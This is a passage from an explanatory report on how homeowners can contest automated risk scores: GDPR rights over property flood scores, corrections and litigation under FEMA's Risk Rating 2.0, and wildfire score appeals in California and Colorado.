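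The package's proposed change to the right of access is less prominent but could matter just as much to people who contest scores. AK Europa notes that the Commission proposed limiting this right to data protection purposes. A lender might then refuse a request for evidence in a loan dispute on the grounds that the dispute isn't about data protection. The Council of the EU's May draft focuses instead on abusive intent, such as offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. That would be safer for refused borrowers, but the draft also lists requests meant to adversely affect a court case. A lender could try to use this against someone who is suing it, although looking for evidence differs from trying to disrupt the case.

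### When a score about a property is personal data

The GDPR protects personal data, which means information relating to a person who can be identified. A flood score describes a building, so the owner may not have any rights over it. That depends on how someone uses the score and whether they can connect it to the owner.

European data protection authorities discussed a similar question in 2007, using the value of a house as an example. The value isn't personal data if it only illustrates prices in a neighbourhood, but it can be if the government uses it to calculate the owner's taxes. The CJEU took the same approach in a 2017 case about exam papers, holding that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect.

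By this reasoning, a flood score on a research map is usually just information about land. If an insurer adds the same score to a customer's file and uses it to set their premium, it becomes personal data. The customer can then ask for a copy of the score and the recorded facts behind it, and have errors in those facts corrected, such as a wrong first-floor height.

The firm that built the flood model may be in a different position, because it might hold only coordinates and building heights, without names. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the CJEU held that such a number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person. A modelling firm can often make that link for a detached house by looking up the owner. It is harder for a block of 50 flats, where one score covers many households. A company that owns a warehouse has no such rights, because the GDPR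 protects only people.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that data wouldn't count as personal for a firm that can't identify anyone, even if the firm later passes the data to a company that can. This would have made it easier for modelling firms to refuse requests from homeowners. White reports that the Council decided to keep the existing definition, but the final text depends on negotiations with Parliament.

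Even when a property score is personal data, the owner can use Article 22 only against an automated decision that affects them significantly. A refusal to insure a family's home would probably qualify, while a premium increase of €20 a year probably wouldn't. If insurers turn down nearly every house above a certain flood score, an owner could argue that the modelling firm is making the decision, just as SCHUFA makes the decision when a bank draws strongly on its score.

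This argument goes further than the CJEU has. The SCHUFA judgment was about profiling, which the GDPR defines as using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or economic situation. The height of a floodplain isn't an aspect of a person in the same sense. Article 22 also covers automated processing other than profiling, so the argument could still succeed. But for now, a European homeowner has a much better chance of correcting the recorded height of a floor than of forcing a review of the flood model.

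## Challenging a flood insurance premium under FEMA's Risk Rating 2.0

American homeowners with federal flood insurance can correct the recorded height of a floor, which may lower their premium, but they can't appeal against the premium or the model behind it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Risk Rating 2.0* (2024), there is no appeal procedure for premium changes under Risk Rating 2.0.

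Risk Rating 2.0 affects most Americans who insure against floods. The federal program has 4.55 million policies, about seven times as many as private insurers have, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026).

### How FEMA calculates a premium

Private companies service most federal flood policies, but FEMA calculates the premiums. An agent enters the address and some facts about the building, such as its foundation type and floor area. FEMA converts the address to a latitude and longitude to find the ground elevation and the distance to water. It combines these with estimates from catastrophe models, which cover flooding from rivers, the sea and heavy rain. The premium also depends on the foundation, the height of the first floor, the cost of rebuilding and recent flood claims.

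The result is the full-risk premium, the price before discounts and caps on yearly increases. Owners can earn discounts, for example by moving machinery above the lowest floor. Communities that do more than the minimum to manage flood risk can also earn a discount of 5% to 45% for everyone insured there.

Federal law limits how fast an existing premium can rise, usually to 18% a year for a main home and 25% for second homes and businesses. A premium below the full-risk level rises within these limits until it reaches that level, while a premium above it drops to that level at the first renewal. People who buy a new policy normally pay the full-risk premium from the start.

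The earlier method dated from the 1970s and used far less information. FEMA looked up the building's zone on a Flood Insurance Rate Map, then considered the type of building and its height relative to the base flood elevation, the level that water would reach in a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year. The method left out flooding from rain and the cost of rebuilding. FEMA argues that owners of cheaper houses paid too much as a result, which kept premiums lower for owners of expensive ones.

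Premiums were easier to challenge before Risk Rating 2.0. Anyone could look up a property's flood zone, a surveyor could measure the building's elevation, and an owner who got the map changed could pay less. Now two neighbours may pay very different premiums, and neither can work out why from a public map.

### What an owner can correct

| What FEMA uses | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| First-floor height and ground elevation | Submit an elevation certificate |
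| Floor area, foundation type, number of floors | Correct the application through the agent or insurer |
| Past flood claims | Send FEMA documents showing that a claim belongs to another property |
| Rebuilding cost | Correct the building facts behind FEMA's estimate, but not replace the estimate |
| Latitude and longitude | Supply them through the insurer, but only if FEMA asks |
| Catastrophe models and the weight of each factor | Nothing |

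An elevation certificate is a form that records how high a building and the ground around it are. It is optional, but it is an owner's best evidence if FEMA has underestimated the height of their first floor. FEMA compares the certificate with its own data and charges whichever premium is lower, according to the *OFIA Fiscal Year 2022 Report* (2023) from its Office of the Flood Insurance Advocate (OFIA). If the certificate shows that the floor is lower than FEMA thought, the owner keeps the lower premium and loses only the surveyor's fee.

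Owners can complete a certificate themselves to report the first-floor height, or hire a surveyor, engineer or architect to certify the ground elevation as well, according to FEMA's *Office of the Flood Insurance Advocate Fiscal Year 2023 Year in Review* (2024). They then give the certificate to their agent.

FEMA has since tightened the requirements. For policies that take effect on or after 1 December 2026, *NFIP Program Changes and Updated Guidance Effective December 1, 2026*, a bulletin to insurers from Asche (2026), the agency's head of flood insurance, requires certificates to be certified, include photographs and show the same address as the policy. The bulletin doesn't specify whether an owner's own signature counts as certification, so anyone planning to measure the floor themselves should ask the insurer first. FEMA is also reviewing the form, but insurers should keep using the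 existing one until the review is complete (*Elevation Certificate and Floodproofing Certificate Under Review*, FEMA, 2026).

Owners who send in a certificate should also check how the insurer entered each fact. FEMA's *OFIA Casework Highlights* describes a New York policyholder who demolished and rebuilt a home to the program's standards, but whose premium didn't fall when the insurer received the new certificate. The Advocate's office noticed possible errors in the recorded foundation type, flood openings and location of machinery. After the policyholder supplied clearer documents, the insurer rewrote the policy and the new premium was $500 lower.

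Homeowners can also check the recorded floor area, which FEMA uses to estimate the cost of rebuilding. For a single-family home, FEMA's *NFIP Flood Insurance Manual* (2024) tells insurers to count only the finished living area and to leave out basements, porches and garages used for parking. If an agent added a 600-square-foot garage to 1,800 square feet of living space, the recorded area would be a third too large.

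Owners have less power over the estimate of their rebuilding cost, which FEMA bases on the application and insurance industry data and reassesses at every renewal. Agents can adjust the five factors that the industry uses most, but not others, such as the quality of the building materials. The Advocate recommended letting owners submit other evidence of the cost. FEMA refused because accepting several sources would make prices inconsistent. That is a reasonable concern for quick quotes, but it doesn't explain why a reviewer couldn't consider an appraisal in the few cases where an owner objects.

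The location is even harder to correct. The Advocate reported that FEMA's coordinates are right for nearly all existing buildings but may be wrong in new developments and very rural areas. If FEMA places a house 200 feet too close to a creek, the address on the policy will still look correct. FEMA asks the insurer for coordinates only when it can't find the property or its result isn't precise enough. The Advocate asked FEMA to let agents and insurers supply better coordinates, but FEMA removed the optional latitude and longitude fields from its application form, effective October 2025, according to Asche (2025), in *NFIP Program Changes and Updated Guidance Effective October 1, 2025*.

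The closest thing to a formal dispute procedure covers a property's past claims. FEMA may charge more when a property has had two or more flood claims within ten years, counting only floods since April 2023. The claims stay with the address, so a new owner can pay a higher premium because of floods that happened before they moved in. An owner who thinks the claim count is wrong can email FEMA evidence, such as documents showing that it linked another address's losses to theirs. FEMA reviews the documents and tells both the owner and the agent its decision.

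Even if the claims are correct, an owner who raises the building high enough, often to at least two feet above the base flood elevation, can ask FEMA to reset the claims count to zero at the next renewal.

Insurers normally record a correction through an endorsement, which amends the existing policy. Asche announced that, as of October 2025, they can no longer cite a rating correction as the reason to cancel and rewrite a policy. This protects owners because their price and discounts can change under a new policy.

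The manual also allows refunds of premiums that owners overpaid in earlier policy years. FEMA revised those rules in October 2025, so anyone who finds an old error can ask the insurer whether it caused an overpayment and how many past years the current edition covers.

### Why a correction may save nothing for years

In a hypothetical example, a family pays $1,000 a year to insure their main home, and FEMA's full-risk premium is $2,500. The family's premium rises by 18% at each renewal until it reaches the full-risk premium. The family then proves that their first floor is higher than FEMA thought, which lowers the full-risk premium to $2,000. Nothing else about the price changes.

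| Renewal | Premium with the error | Premium after the correction | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,180 | $1,180 | $0 |
| 2 | $1,392 | $1,392 | $0 |
| 3 | $1,643 | $1,643 | $0 |
| 4 | $1,939 | $1,939 | $0 |
| 5 | $2,288 | $2,000 | $288 |
| 6 | $2,500 | $2,000 | $500 |

If the starting premium is $P$ and the full-risk premium is $F$, the premium at renewal $n$ is

$$\min\{F,\ 1.18^n P\}.$$

Correcting the floor height changes $F$, but the family's first four renewal bills depend only on $P$ and the cap. From the sixth renewal on, the correction saves them $500 a year.

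If a surveyor charged the policyholders $600, they wouldn't recover the fee until the sixth renewal. If they found the error after the fourth renewal, they wouldn't get a refund, because it wouldn't have changed their bills up to then.

A correction saves money sooner when the current premium is close to the full-risk premium. If the correct full-risk premium were $900, the family's bill would fall below $1,000 at the next renewal. The owner of a second home would benefit one year earlier than the owner of a main home, because the second home's premium rises by 25% a year and would pass $2,000 at the fourth renewal.

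The family could reasonably put off the survey, but if they pay a renewal bill more than 30 days late, they can lose the cap and owe the full-risk premium at once. The error would then cost them $500 in the first year. According to FEMA, the Advocate's office reviewed 30 cases from the third quarter of 2022 and found that the average premium would have risen by $122 with the cap and by $2,598 without it. Those cases involved people in trouble who had asked for help, so the average policyholder would lose less.

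A buyer who takes out a new policy on the house would also pay the full-risk premium immediately. They can avoid this by taking over the seller's policy or transferring its discounts, if they arrange it before the sale closes.

### What a flood map appeal changes

FEMA still publishes flood maps and lets people dispute them. Before a new map becomes official, FEMA releases a preliminary version and holds a formal appeal period, when residents and local officials can submit better scientific or technical data. Once the map is official, an owner can request a Letter of Map Amendment, in which FEMA decides whether a particular building or plot belongs in the high-risk zone. FEMA may remove a house from the zone because of its location or because it stands high enough.

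A successful map amendment can free the owner from having to buy flood insurance. Federal law requires it for buildings that secure federally backed mortgages and are in a Special Flood Hazard Area, where the chance of flooding is at least 1% a year. Lenders can still require insurance for buildings outside that area, including those removed by a map amendment.

Winning a map appeal no longer lowers the premium, because FEMA stopped using flood zones to set prices. An owner could prove that their house doesn't belong in the high-risk zone and still face a full-risk premium of $2,500. The two results can both be correct, because the high-risk zone shows where a flood with a 1% yearly chance would reach, while the pricing models also include rarer floods and heavy rain. FEMA accepts challenges to the engineering behind its maps but has no similar process for the engineering behind its prices.

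Communities have lost influence too. A town that built a drainage system could once get its flood map redrawn, which lowered residents' premiums. Under Risk Rating 2.0, a new map may not have that effect. The Advocate recommended that FEMA find ways to use more local data in its models. FEMA replied that it needs data available nationwide, and that otherwise towns able to pay for specialised engineering studies would have an unfair advantage. That would be a problem, but requiring nationwide data also excludes good evidence from towns that have it. FEMA could instead help poorer towns pay for the studies.

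### What policyholders complain about

A 2014 law required FEMA to appoint an advocate for people with flood insurance. The advocate's office answers questions, helps fix individual problems and recommends changes, which FEMA can decline.

In fiscal year 2022, 962 customers contacted the Advocate, about one for every 4,900 policyholders. The office acknowledges that they aren't a representative sample, and many people with wrong premiums probably never learn that the office exists. The next year it received 1,006 inquiries, nearly twice as many as in 2020. FEMA reports that 650 of the 1,006 were about underwriting, which includes prices, renewals and cancellations, 183 were about claims, and 51 were about maps.

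About a third of the underwriting inquiries concerned lapsed policies. Another 24%, or roughly 156, came from people who wanted to understand their risk and how FEMA had calculated their premium. Such questions had been the most common underwriting topic in 2022.

Policyholders told the Advocate that their insurers couldn't explain the new prices. The Advocate recommended that FEMA tell people whom to contact inside the agency when public materials didn't answer their questions. FEMA responded by encouraging policyholders to ask their agent or insurer, which sends them back to the companies that couldn't explain the prices.

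Even checking the arithmetic can be difficult. One customer lived in a community with a 25% discount and had an undiscounted premium of $3,716. A quarter of that is $929, but the bill showed a discount of only $507. That is 25% of $2,028, so the discount presumably applied to only part of the premium, but the customer couldn't tell which part.

FEMA has published its methodology, along with guides and videos, but the methodology is highly technical, and the agency didn't design it to help homeowners calculate their own premiums. The Advocate also wanted each bill to identify the factors that most influenced that customer's price. From December 2026, the page summarising a policy must include a link to information about how FEMA calculates premiums, but a general explanation won't show owners whether FEMA has the wrong floor height or distance from water for their home.

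At the end of 2022, the median policy cost $689, compared with a full-risk price of $1,288, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The figures are cited in *The $2.6+ Billion That Remains* by Neptune Flood, which sells competing private insurance and so has an interest in drawing attention to the gap. A main home with those two prices would reach the full-risk premium at its fourth renewal. Many policies have much larger gaps, and the GAO estimated that it could take until 2037 for 95% of policies to reach their full-risk premiums, the Congressional Research Service reports.

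The evidence on accuracy is better for the program as a whole than for individual homes. Dusseau and colleagues found that predicted average losses roughly matched actual ones, but that doesn't show that any particular owner's premium is right.

### The lawsuit by Louisiana and nine other states

In June 2023 Louisiana, Florida, Idaho, Kentucky, Mississippi, Montana, North Dakota, South Carolina, Texas and Virginia sued the federal government to overturn Risk Rating 2.0. Unlike an owner's correction, the lawsuit challenges the method itself.

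The states argue, among other things, that FEMA exceeded its authority. According to Caudle, Dowler and Hornstein, the lawsuit relies partly on the Supreme Court's decision in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides questions of great economic and political importance. The states also claim that FEMA improperly considered future climate change, as the title of the Climate Litigation Database's *Lawsuit Challenged New FEMA Methodology for Setting Flood Insurance Rates* indicates. The Congressional Research Service explains that future climate change doesn't raise the premium for a given year, but that premiums will rise if the flood risk does.

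Another objection is secrecy. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Jeff Landry Flood Insurance Lawsuit Summary Sheet* contrasts the old method, which used historical data that anyone could see, with the new one, which uses hypothetical floods. It adds that people can't find out how flood frequency affects their premium. It is fair to criticize how little an individual can check, but simulating floods isn't a flaw in itself, because a town's 50 years of records may not include the rare flood that would destroy most of its houses.

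The states also accuse FEMA of breaking its promises to homeowners who paid for flood protection expecting lower premiums. They claim premiums rise by an average of 1,000% in some areas. Even if the full-risk premium is that much higher, an 18% cap on annual increases means the owner of a main home wouldn't pay it until the fifteenth renewal.

FEMA rejects the claim that it lacked authority. Its *Risk Rating 2.0* (2025) argues that the National Flood Insurance Act has required the agency since 1968 to review its rates and revise them if necessary. FEMA also says it must base undiscounted premiums on accepted actuarial principles and has no authority to consider whether people can afford them.

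In March 2024 Judge Darrel James Papillion refused to block Risk Rating 2.0 while the case continued. He cited problems that could arise from suspending a system that was already fully in place, WGCU News (2024) reported. He still allowed all but one of the states' claims to proceed, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Statement from Attorney General Liz Murrill on lawsuit challenging FEMA’s Risk Rating*.

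FEMA argued that the states had no standing to sue. Insurance Business' *Federal judge rules against multiple states in National Flood Insurance Program case* reports that the judge disagreed, because higher premiums could lead homeowners to drop their insurance, leaving the states with higher rebuilding costs after a flood. The case can therefore go ahead without anyone showing that FEMA miscalculated any premium.

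The government kept defending the case after the change of president in 2025. In late July 2026 the Justice Department filed a 126-page request to dismiss it, according to *Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs* (Frank, 2026). The request largely repeated the Biden administration's arguments, but added that the FEMA Review Council, which President Trump had created, recommended in May 2026 that FEMA continue with the method. Four of the council's 12 members come from states that are suing, which is politically awkward for those states but has little bearing on whether the method is legal.

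Both sides were due to file further briefs in November 2026. Caudle and colleagues expect the case to end up in the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which has a reputation for ruling against regulators.

A victory for the states could help many people who have no other way to challenge the method, but it wouldn't correct wrong information about anyone's house. It could also hurt the policyholders who pay less under Risk Rating 2.0, roughly 20% of the total according to Frank.

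### The case for risk-based prices and the affordability objection

FEMA reports that over 50 years the program collected $60 billion in premiums and paid $96 billion in costs. Taxpayers covered part of the difference. An insurance industry representative told the Senate in May 2025 that the program was $22 billion in debt, even after the government had forgiven $16 billion. FEMA argues that risk-based prices will strengthen the program's finances and stop some policyholders from paying more than their fair share.

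People also learn about flood risk from insurance prices. Someone choosing between two houses may not read a flood study but will notice if one costs $2,000 a year more to insure. Environmental groups support Risk Rating 2.0 partly because higher premiums discourage building in places that flood.

That argument is weaker for people who already live there. A retired couple who bought their house 30 years ago can't undo that decision, and raising the house may cost more than they have. Frank reports that people with federal flood insurance in Louisiana are concentrated in low- and middle-income areas along the coast, while those in other coastal states tend to be wealthier.

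High premiums can also defeat the purpose of the program by driving people out of it. Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis* cites a December 2025 study which found that the price increases substantially reduced the number of people with coverage, and that the declines were steep in lower-income communities. Hundreds of thousands of people appear to have dropped their insurance since the change, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Flood insurance costs are rising. Florida keeps paying, other states drop it*. They still face the same flood risk, but must now pay for the damage themselves or rely on disaster aid.

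A premium can accurately reflect a family's risk and still be more than they can afford, in which case correcting the record won't help them. The Advocate's office wants Congress to fund assistance based on income, which would let FEMA keep charging risk-based prices while poorer households paid less. That seems better than holding down everyone's premium, since a general discount also goes to owners of expensive beach houses. But Congress would have to approve this, and for now the yearly cap is the main protection against sudden increases.

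Another of the FEMA Review Council's proposals would make errors in the full-risk premium affect customers much sooner. The council suggested a marketplace in which customers would have to take a private policy if an approved insurer offered one for no more than 10% above FEMA's full-risk price. For the family whose correct full-risk premium is $2,000, the limit would be $2,200. If FEMA's figure were still $2,500, the limit would be $2,750, and a private offer of $2,600 would force the family out of the federal program because of an error that had not yet cost them anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that it isn't clear how FEMA could make people leave, and the council accepts that reforming the program would require legislation.

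## Appealing a wildfire risk score in California and Colorado

Unlike federal flood policyholders, homeowners in California and Colorado can appeal the risk score itself. California's right of appeal comes from a regulation that took effect in October 2022 and gave insurers 180 days to set up a procedure. A similar Colorado law applies to policies issued or renewed since 1 July 2026. In both states, homeowners appeal to the insurer that assigned the score.

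### What goes into a wildfire score

Some inputs to a wildfire score describe the land, such as its slope, the vegetation on and around it, and how easily fire engines can reach it. Others describe the building and what the owner has done to protect it. A fire-rated roof and ember-resistant vents reduce the risk, as does clearing plants and wooden objects away from the walls. Insurers use different models and scales, so a 7 from one company may indicate less risk than a 5 from another.

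Research on which of these features matter most is limited. *From Risk to Reward* (Ludington, Liao and Walls, 2025) cites studies that generally found that a building's features matter more than cleared space, and that clearing matters more close to the house than farther away. Fire also spreads between houses, so a family's risk depends partly on their neighbors' roofs and gardens.

A high score can lead an insurer to raise the premium, refuse a new customer, or decline to renew an existing policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Insurers don’t want to cover California homeowners’ wildfire risk* (2024) reports that from 2019, nonrenewal rates in California's high- and very high-risk areas grew to 14%, compared with 3% in moderate-risk areas and 2% in low-risk ones. In 2025, Utah had the highest statewide nonrenewal rate in the country, at about 4.5%, and California had the second highest, according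 to Woodhouse's *In 2025, Utah had US’ highest home insurance nonrenewal rate* (2026). Owners whom ordinary insurers turn down can often buy a more basic policy from their state's FAIR Plan, an insurer of last resort.

### California's procedure

The California procedure is in section 2644.9 of the California Code of Regulations, *Consideration of Mitigation Factors; Wildfire Risk Models*. It works like this:

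1. An insurer that uses wildfire risk to set someone's premium sends that person their score in writing, with the range of possible scores, an explanation and a notice of the right to appeal.
2. The owner appeals to the insurer, orally or in writing. An owner who goes through an agent or broker may have to wait up to five days for them to pass the appeal on.
3. The insurer acknowledges the appeal in writing within 10 days, or within five if it came through an agent or broker.
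4. The insurer reconsiders the score and sends a written decision within 30 days of receiving the appeal.
5. An owner who still disagrees can ask the California Department of Insurance for help. The insurer must tell them so and give them the Department's hotline number. It must also send the Department a copy of a denied appeal if the Department asks for one.

The appeal provisions set no deadline for owners. They also don't mention any power for the Department to replace the insurer's score with its own. Owners can still complain to the insurance commissioner at any time, and they keep their other legal remedies.

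If an owner hasn't taken a protective measure that could lower the score, the insurer must state in its explanation how many dollars the measure would take off the premium. The California Department of Insurance's *FAQ* (2025) doesn't allow the insurer to give an average or a range. This counterfactual explanation is mainly useful for recourse, but it can also expose a mistake. If the insurer offers $12 off for enclosing the eaves of a house whose eaves are already enclosed, the owner knows that an input is wrong.

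California requires insurers to give a discount for each of ten measures on the property, such as a Class A (most fire-resistant) roof or a clear strip within five feet of the walls. Insurers can't meet this requirement just by adjusting the risk score. But when someone appeals a score, the insurer must consider finished work when deciding whether to also change the score.

An insurer that requires an inspection to prove the work was done must offer a free one. It must also accept an inspection by a local fire department or CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, but it can't make a certificate from them the only acceptable proof.

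The regulation allows unusually little secrecy. Anything an insurer files about its wildfire model, including data and algorithms, is open to public inspection, even if the insurer or the firm that built the model claims it as a trade secret. In practice, the Department requires insurers to publish only enough data and documentation for others to review the inputs and outputs behind the discounts, not the model itself. An owner probably couldn't recalculate their own score from that, but they might learn which facts to check.

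### Colorado's law, regulation and bulletin

Colorado lawmakers borrowed much of California's approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1182* (2025) requires insurers to send a yearly notice with the property's score, the range of possible scores, the main property features that influenced the score, and how each protective measure could affect it. The notice must also warn that other insurers may use different models and reach different scores. This warning is justified because wildfire models disagree considerably about individual homes. The time limits for answering an appeal are the same as California's, and the law also covers Colorado's FAIR Plan.

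The bill's sponsors wanted owners to see the calculation. People sometimes miss out on lower rates because insurers aren't forthcoming about what goes into a score, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Law to Save Coloradans Money on Property Insurance Goes Into Effect*. But lawmakers removed one of the most useful parts of the original bill, a requirement that insurers state in the notice how the score affected the premium. Under the final law, an owner may learn that they scored 62 out of 100 without learning whether this adds $50 or $2,000 to their bill.

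Colorado's Regulation 5-1-28, which has more detailed rules, took effect on 1 October 2026. Owners have 30 days after receiving a nonrenewal notice to appeal with evidence of work done to protect the property from wildfire, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Colorado regulation on insurer and FAIR Plan wildfire mitigation disclosure requirements* (2026). Insurers must have a written appeal process with criteria for evidence and rules on when premium changes apply, and they face penalties for violations, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Sets New Standard for Wildfire Transparency*.

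The Colorado Division of Insurance's *DRAFT Proposed New Regulation 5-1-XX* would require an insurer that lowers a score on appeal to apply the change from the start of the current policy. An insurer that raises a score would have to wait until the next renewal, a sensible protection because people might not appeal if they could end up with a higher bill at once. Insurers would also have to explain denials in detail and give owners another 30 days if their evidence was incomplete. These rules are only a draft, so owners should check the adopted text before relying on them.

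The third document, Bulletin B-5.56, contains sample notices for insurers to send. The state regulator issued it in February 2026 and added more forms on 6 April, according to AAIS's *Colorado Issues Amended Bulletin Regarding Certain Written Notices* (2026). The bulletin is guidance and doesn't bind insurers.

Colorado is much less open than California about the models. Insurers must give them to the regulator, but the law treats them as trade secrets and exempts them from public records requests. *Colorado regulations related to wildfire* (Sugrim, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 another regulation, 5-1-29, will require insurers to document and justify any wildfire model they use to set premiums. The regulator will then be able to identify a bad model, but homeowners who suspect one will have only their own score as evidence.

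### Price, refusal and nonrenewal

California's right of appeal covers only scores that insurers use to set premiums, not scores they use to decide who can get or keep a policy. This is a serious gap, because losing a policy is usually worse than paying more for it. Consumer Watchdog (2021) asked the state to extend disclosure and appeals to the second kind of score, and Consumer Watchdog (2022) again urged it to strengthen the appeal rules, but the final regulation still refers only to the premium.

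Suppose an insurer uses one score both to set prices and to decide which policies to renew, and it doesn't renew policies on houses that score above 8. An owner whose house scores 9 can appeal because the score affected their premium, and the insurer may renew the policy if the appeal lowers the score. But the regulation doesn't require the insurer to reconsider the nonrenewal. If the insurer uses a separate score only to decide whom to cover, the owner has no right under this regulation to see or appeal that score.

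Colorado's law covers scores that insurers use to "underwrite, nonrenew, price" or surcharge a policy. (Underwriting means deciding whether to insure someone, and on what terms.) Insurers must include the score with a nonrenewal notice. Two of the template notices are for insurers that use scores only to decide eligibility, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Insurers Now Required to Give Annual Wildfire Risk and Mitigation Discount*. One of these is for insurers with separate conditions about protective work, whose customers may be able to qualify by doing the work even though it won't change their score.

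A successful appeal may not lead to renewal, because the law doesn't require an insurer to renew a policy after correcting a score. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Guidance for Insurers Regarding Annual Written Notice to Policyholders on Risk Scores* (2026) includes a model notice in which the insurer promises to consider a successful appeal when it reconsiders whether to renew. But if an appeal lowers a house's score from 9 to 8 and the insurer's limit is 7, the owner still has to find another insurer.

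Time is also short. An owner who uses all 30 days to appeal may wait another 30 for the answer, so two months can pass after the nonrenewal notice. The original bill would have guaranteed people their score at least 90 days before a nonrenewal, but lawmakers dropped that requirement too. If a policy was due to expire during the appeal, the draft regulation would have kept it running for at least 10 days after the decision, which isn't long to find cover for a house that one insurer has just rejected.

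Colorado can protect homeowners after a large fire without requiring them to contest their scores. The Aspen Acres Fire damaged or destroyed an estimated 200 or more homes in 2026, and the regulator responded by banning insurers for 60 days from cancelling or refusing to renew policies because of a home's location in the affected areas, Sugrim reports. The ban, which began on 19 August, gave owners time but didn't change their scores.

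### Disagreeing with a score or proving it inaccurate

Californians can appeal a wildfire risk score just because they disagree with it. Colorado's original bill also used the word "disagrees", but the final law allows an appeal when a score "is inaccurate" and the owner provides evidence of protective work on the property or in the community.

Read literally, this would prevent an owner from appealing if their only complaint is that the insurer has recorded their land as steeper than it is. The law also defines protective work on a property as work demonstrated by a certification, such as the "Wildfire Prepared Home" designation from the Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety (IBHS), a research group that the insurance industry supports. Under that definition, owners who cleared their own brush and photographed the result might not qualify either.

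The regulator reads the law more generously. Under its model notice, anyone who disagrees with the insurer's information can appeal, and can submit photographs, invoices and "other evidence" of the work. Another part of the law supports this reading, because it lists clearing space and making the building more fire-resistant as examples of protective work, alongside certification. Most insurers will probably follow the notice, but the wording of the law would support an insurer that refused to hear a complaint about slope.

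In Huang and Grote's terms, California has almost no triggering standard, while Colorado expects evidence before a review begins. Neither state has set an overturn standard. The insurer has to reconsider the score, but the rules don't specify what evidence should change it. An owner with good documents can appeal in either state, so the difference matters more to someone who can tell that a score looks odd but doesn't know why, since the insurer or its supplier may hold the data that would explain it.

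### A score of 7 beside two scores of 3

One such owner, Mazerik, describes his case in *Appeal of Wildfire Risk Score*, a post on the website of United Policyholders, a consumer group. He has a policy from California's FAIR Plan and a wildfire score of 7, while both of his neighbours on the same road have a 3. His premium is nearly twice theirs. The insurer cited high surrounding vegetation, a steep slope and high vegetation on neighbouring land, but he writes that his neighbours' properties are identical in these respects. The post gives only his side of the dispute.

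Several different mistakes could produce a gap like this, and each needs its own evidence.

| Possible complaint | Evidence | Appeal in California | Appeal in Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer has the slope or vegetation wrong | Survey, measured distances, dated photographs | Yes | Yes, on the regulator's reading |
| The score leaves out finished work | Receipts, photographs, a fire department inspection | Yes | Yes |
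| Neighbours with the same features score lower | Their score notices, and proof that the features match | Yes | Doubtful without proof of an error |
| The model gives slope too much weight | Loss records from many houses | Yes, but with little chance | Probably not |

Alexis Ricci, a staff member at United Policyholders, advises Mazerik that the key is to show that his risk factors are materially the same as his neighbours'. That would give the insurer good reason to look again, but it wouldn't prove that his own score is wrong, because the mistake may be in his neighbours' scores, as in Freiesleben and colleagues' loan example. If 7 is the right score for all three houses, the FAIR Plan has undercharged the neighbours and Mazerik has no claim to a 3.

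The neighbours' scores are more useful for finding the error. If the neighbours share their notices, Mazerik can compare the listed features one by one. If a neighbour's notice lists a moderate slope and his lists a high one, he would know to have the slope measured. If the listed features all match, the difference may be in something the notices leave out, such as the roof.

Ricci also suggests asking the FAIR Plan which measurements it used and where it got them. The source is often a data company such as Verisk or CoreLogic. If the discrepancy is large, Mazerik can ask for a site inspection. Ricci says the window for appeals is typically 30 to 60 days. California's regulation doesn't set a deadline for appeals, but appealing within 30 days would be safer than arguing about the deadline later.

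### Scores that rely on aerial images

Ricci lists outdated aerial images among the things to check. Insurers and their suppliers use these images to judge roofs and vegetation without visiting, and a picture taken in March will still show brush that the owner cleared in June. The picture may also show the wrong house, or a neighbour's tree hanging over the roof.

An owner who suspects that a score relies on an outdated image should ask for the image and its date. Dated photographs from the ground can then show what has changed, and a contractor's invoice can show when the work was done. A fire department inspection is probably the strongest evidence, because the inspector has visited the property and has no stake in the premium.

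The owner's right to appeal depends on how the insurer used the picture. If the insurer used it to calculate a wildfire score that affected the premium, California's appeal procedure applies. If the insurer dropped the house because its roof looked worn, without using a wildfire score, neither state's wildfire rules clearly help the owner.

Colorado's regulator has also drafted a bulletin on aerial photographs. Proposed revisions would delete the bulletin's references to pricing, rating tiers and limits on coverage, and leave the word "underwriting". The Consumer Federation of America objects, pointing out that underwriting normally includes all the deleted items, so it is unclear what the word would cover without them. This matters to customers whose insurers keep them but charge them more because of a photograph.

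### How much fireproofing saves

The discounts for protective work in California are small, and the regulator's minimum discount is $1 per required measure. Ludington and colleagues collected the discounts from insurers' filings and found that a household that took every qualifying measure and lived in a community in the fire-safety program Firewise USA would save only about $100 a year on average. At that rate, a $10,000 renovation would take about a century to pay for itself.

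The savings are so low partly because most insurers apply the discount only to the wildfire part of the premium. If that part is $400 of a $2,000 bill, a 10% discount saves $40 instead of $200.

Work to protect a house from wildfire can be effective. Ludington and colleagues cite a study of California's building code for fire-prone areas, which requires fire-resistant roofs, siding and vents in new houses. Homes built under the code were 13 percentage points less likely to be destroyed than similar older ones, in a sample where 39% of homes burned down. That is a reduction of about a third, but it comes from building a whole house to the code, not from replacing the vents on an old one.

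Ludington and colleagues think the discounts are small mainly because a house's safety depends partly on its neighbours, and because researchers know less about protection from wildfire than from wind. California's rules may also play a part, since an insurer that can't recover the cost of a discount has a reason to keep it low. The state assumes that the discounts won't affect insurers' overall income, and it won't let insurers raise other rates to make up for the discounts unless they can show which customers will get which discount. Ludington and colleagues found only four cases in which the state had allowed this.

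The study measured discounts, so it doesn't show how often finished work lowers a score. In California an owner could earn every discount and keep the same score. If Mazerik paid nearly $6,000 a year and his neighbours paid $3,000, a successful appeal of his score could save him almost $3,000 a year, about 30 times the average saving from doing all the work.

### Objections from the industry and from consumer groups

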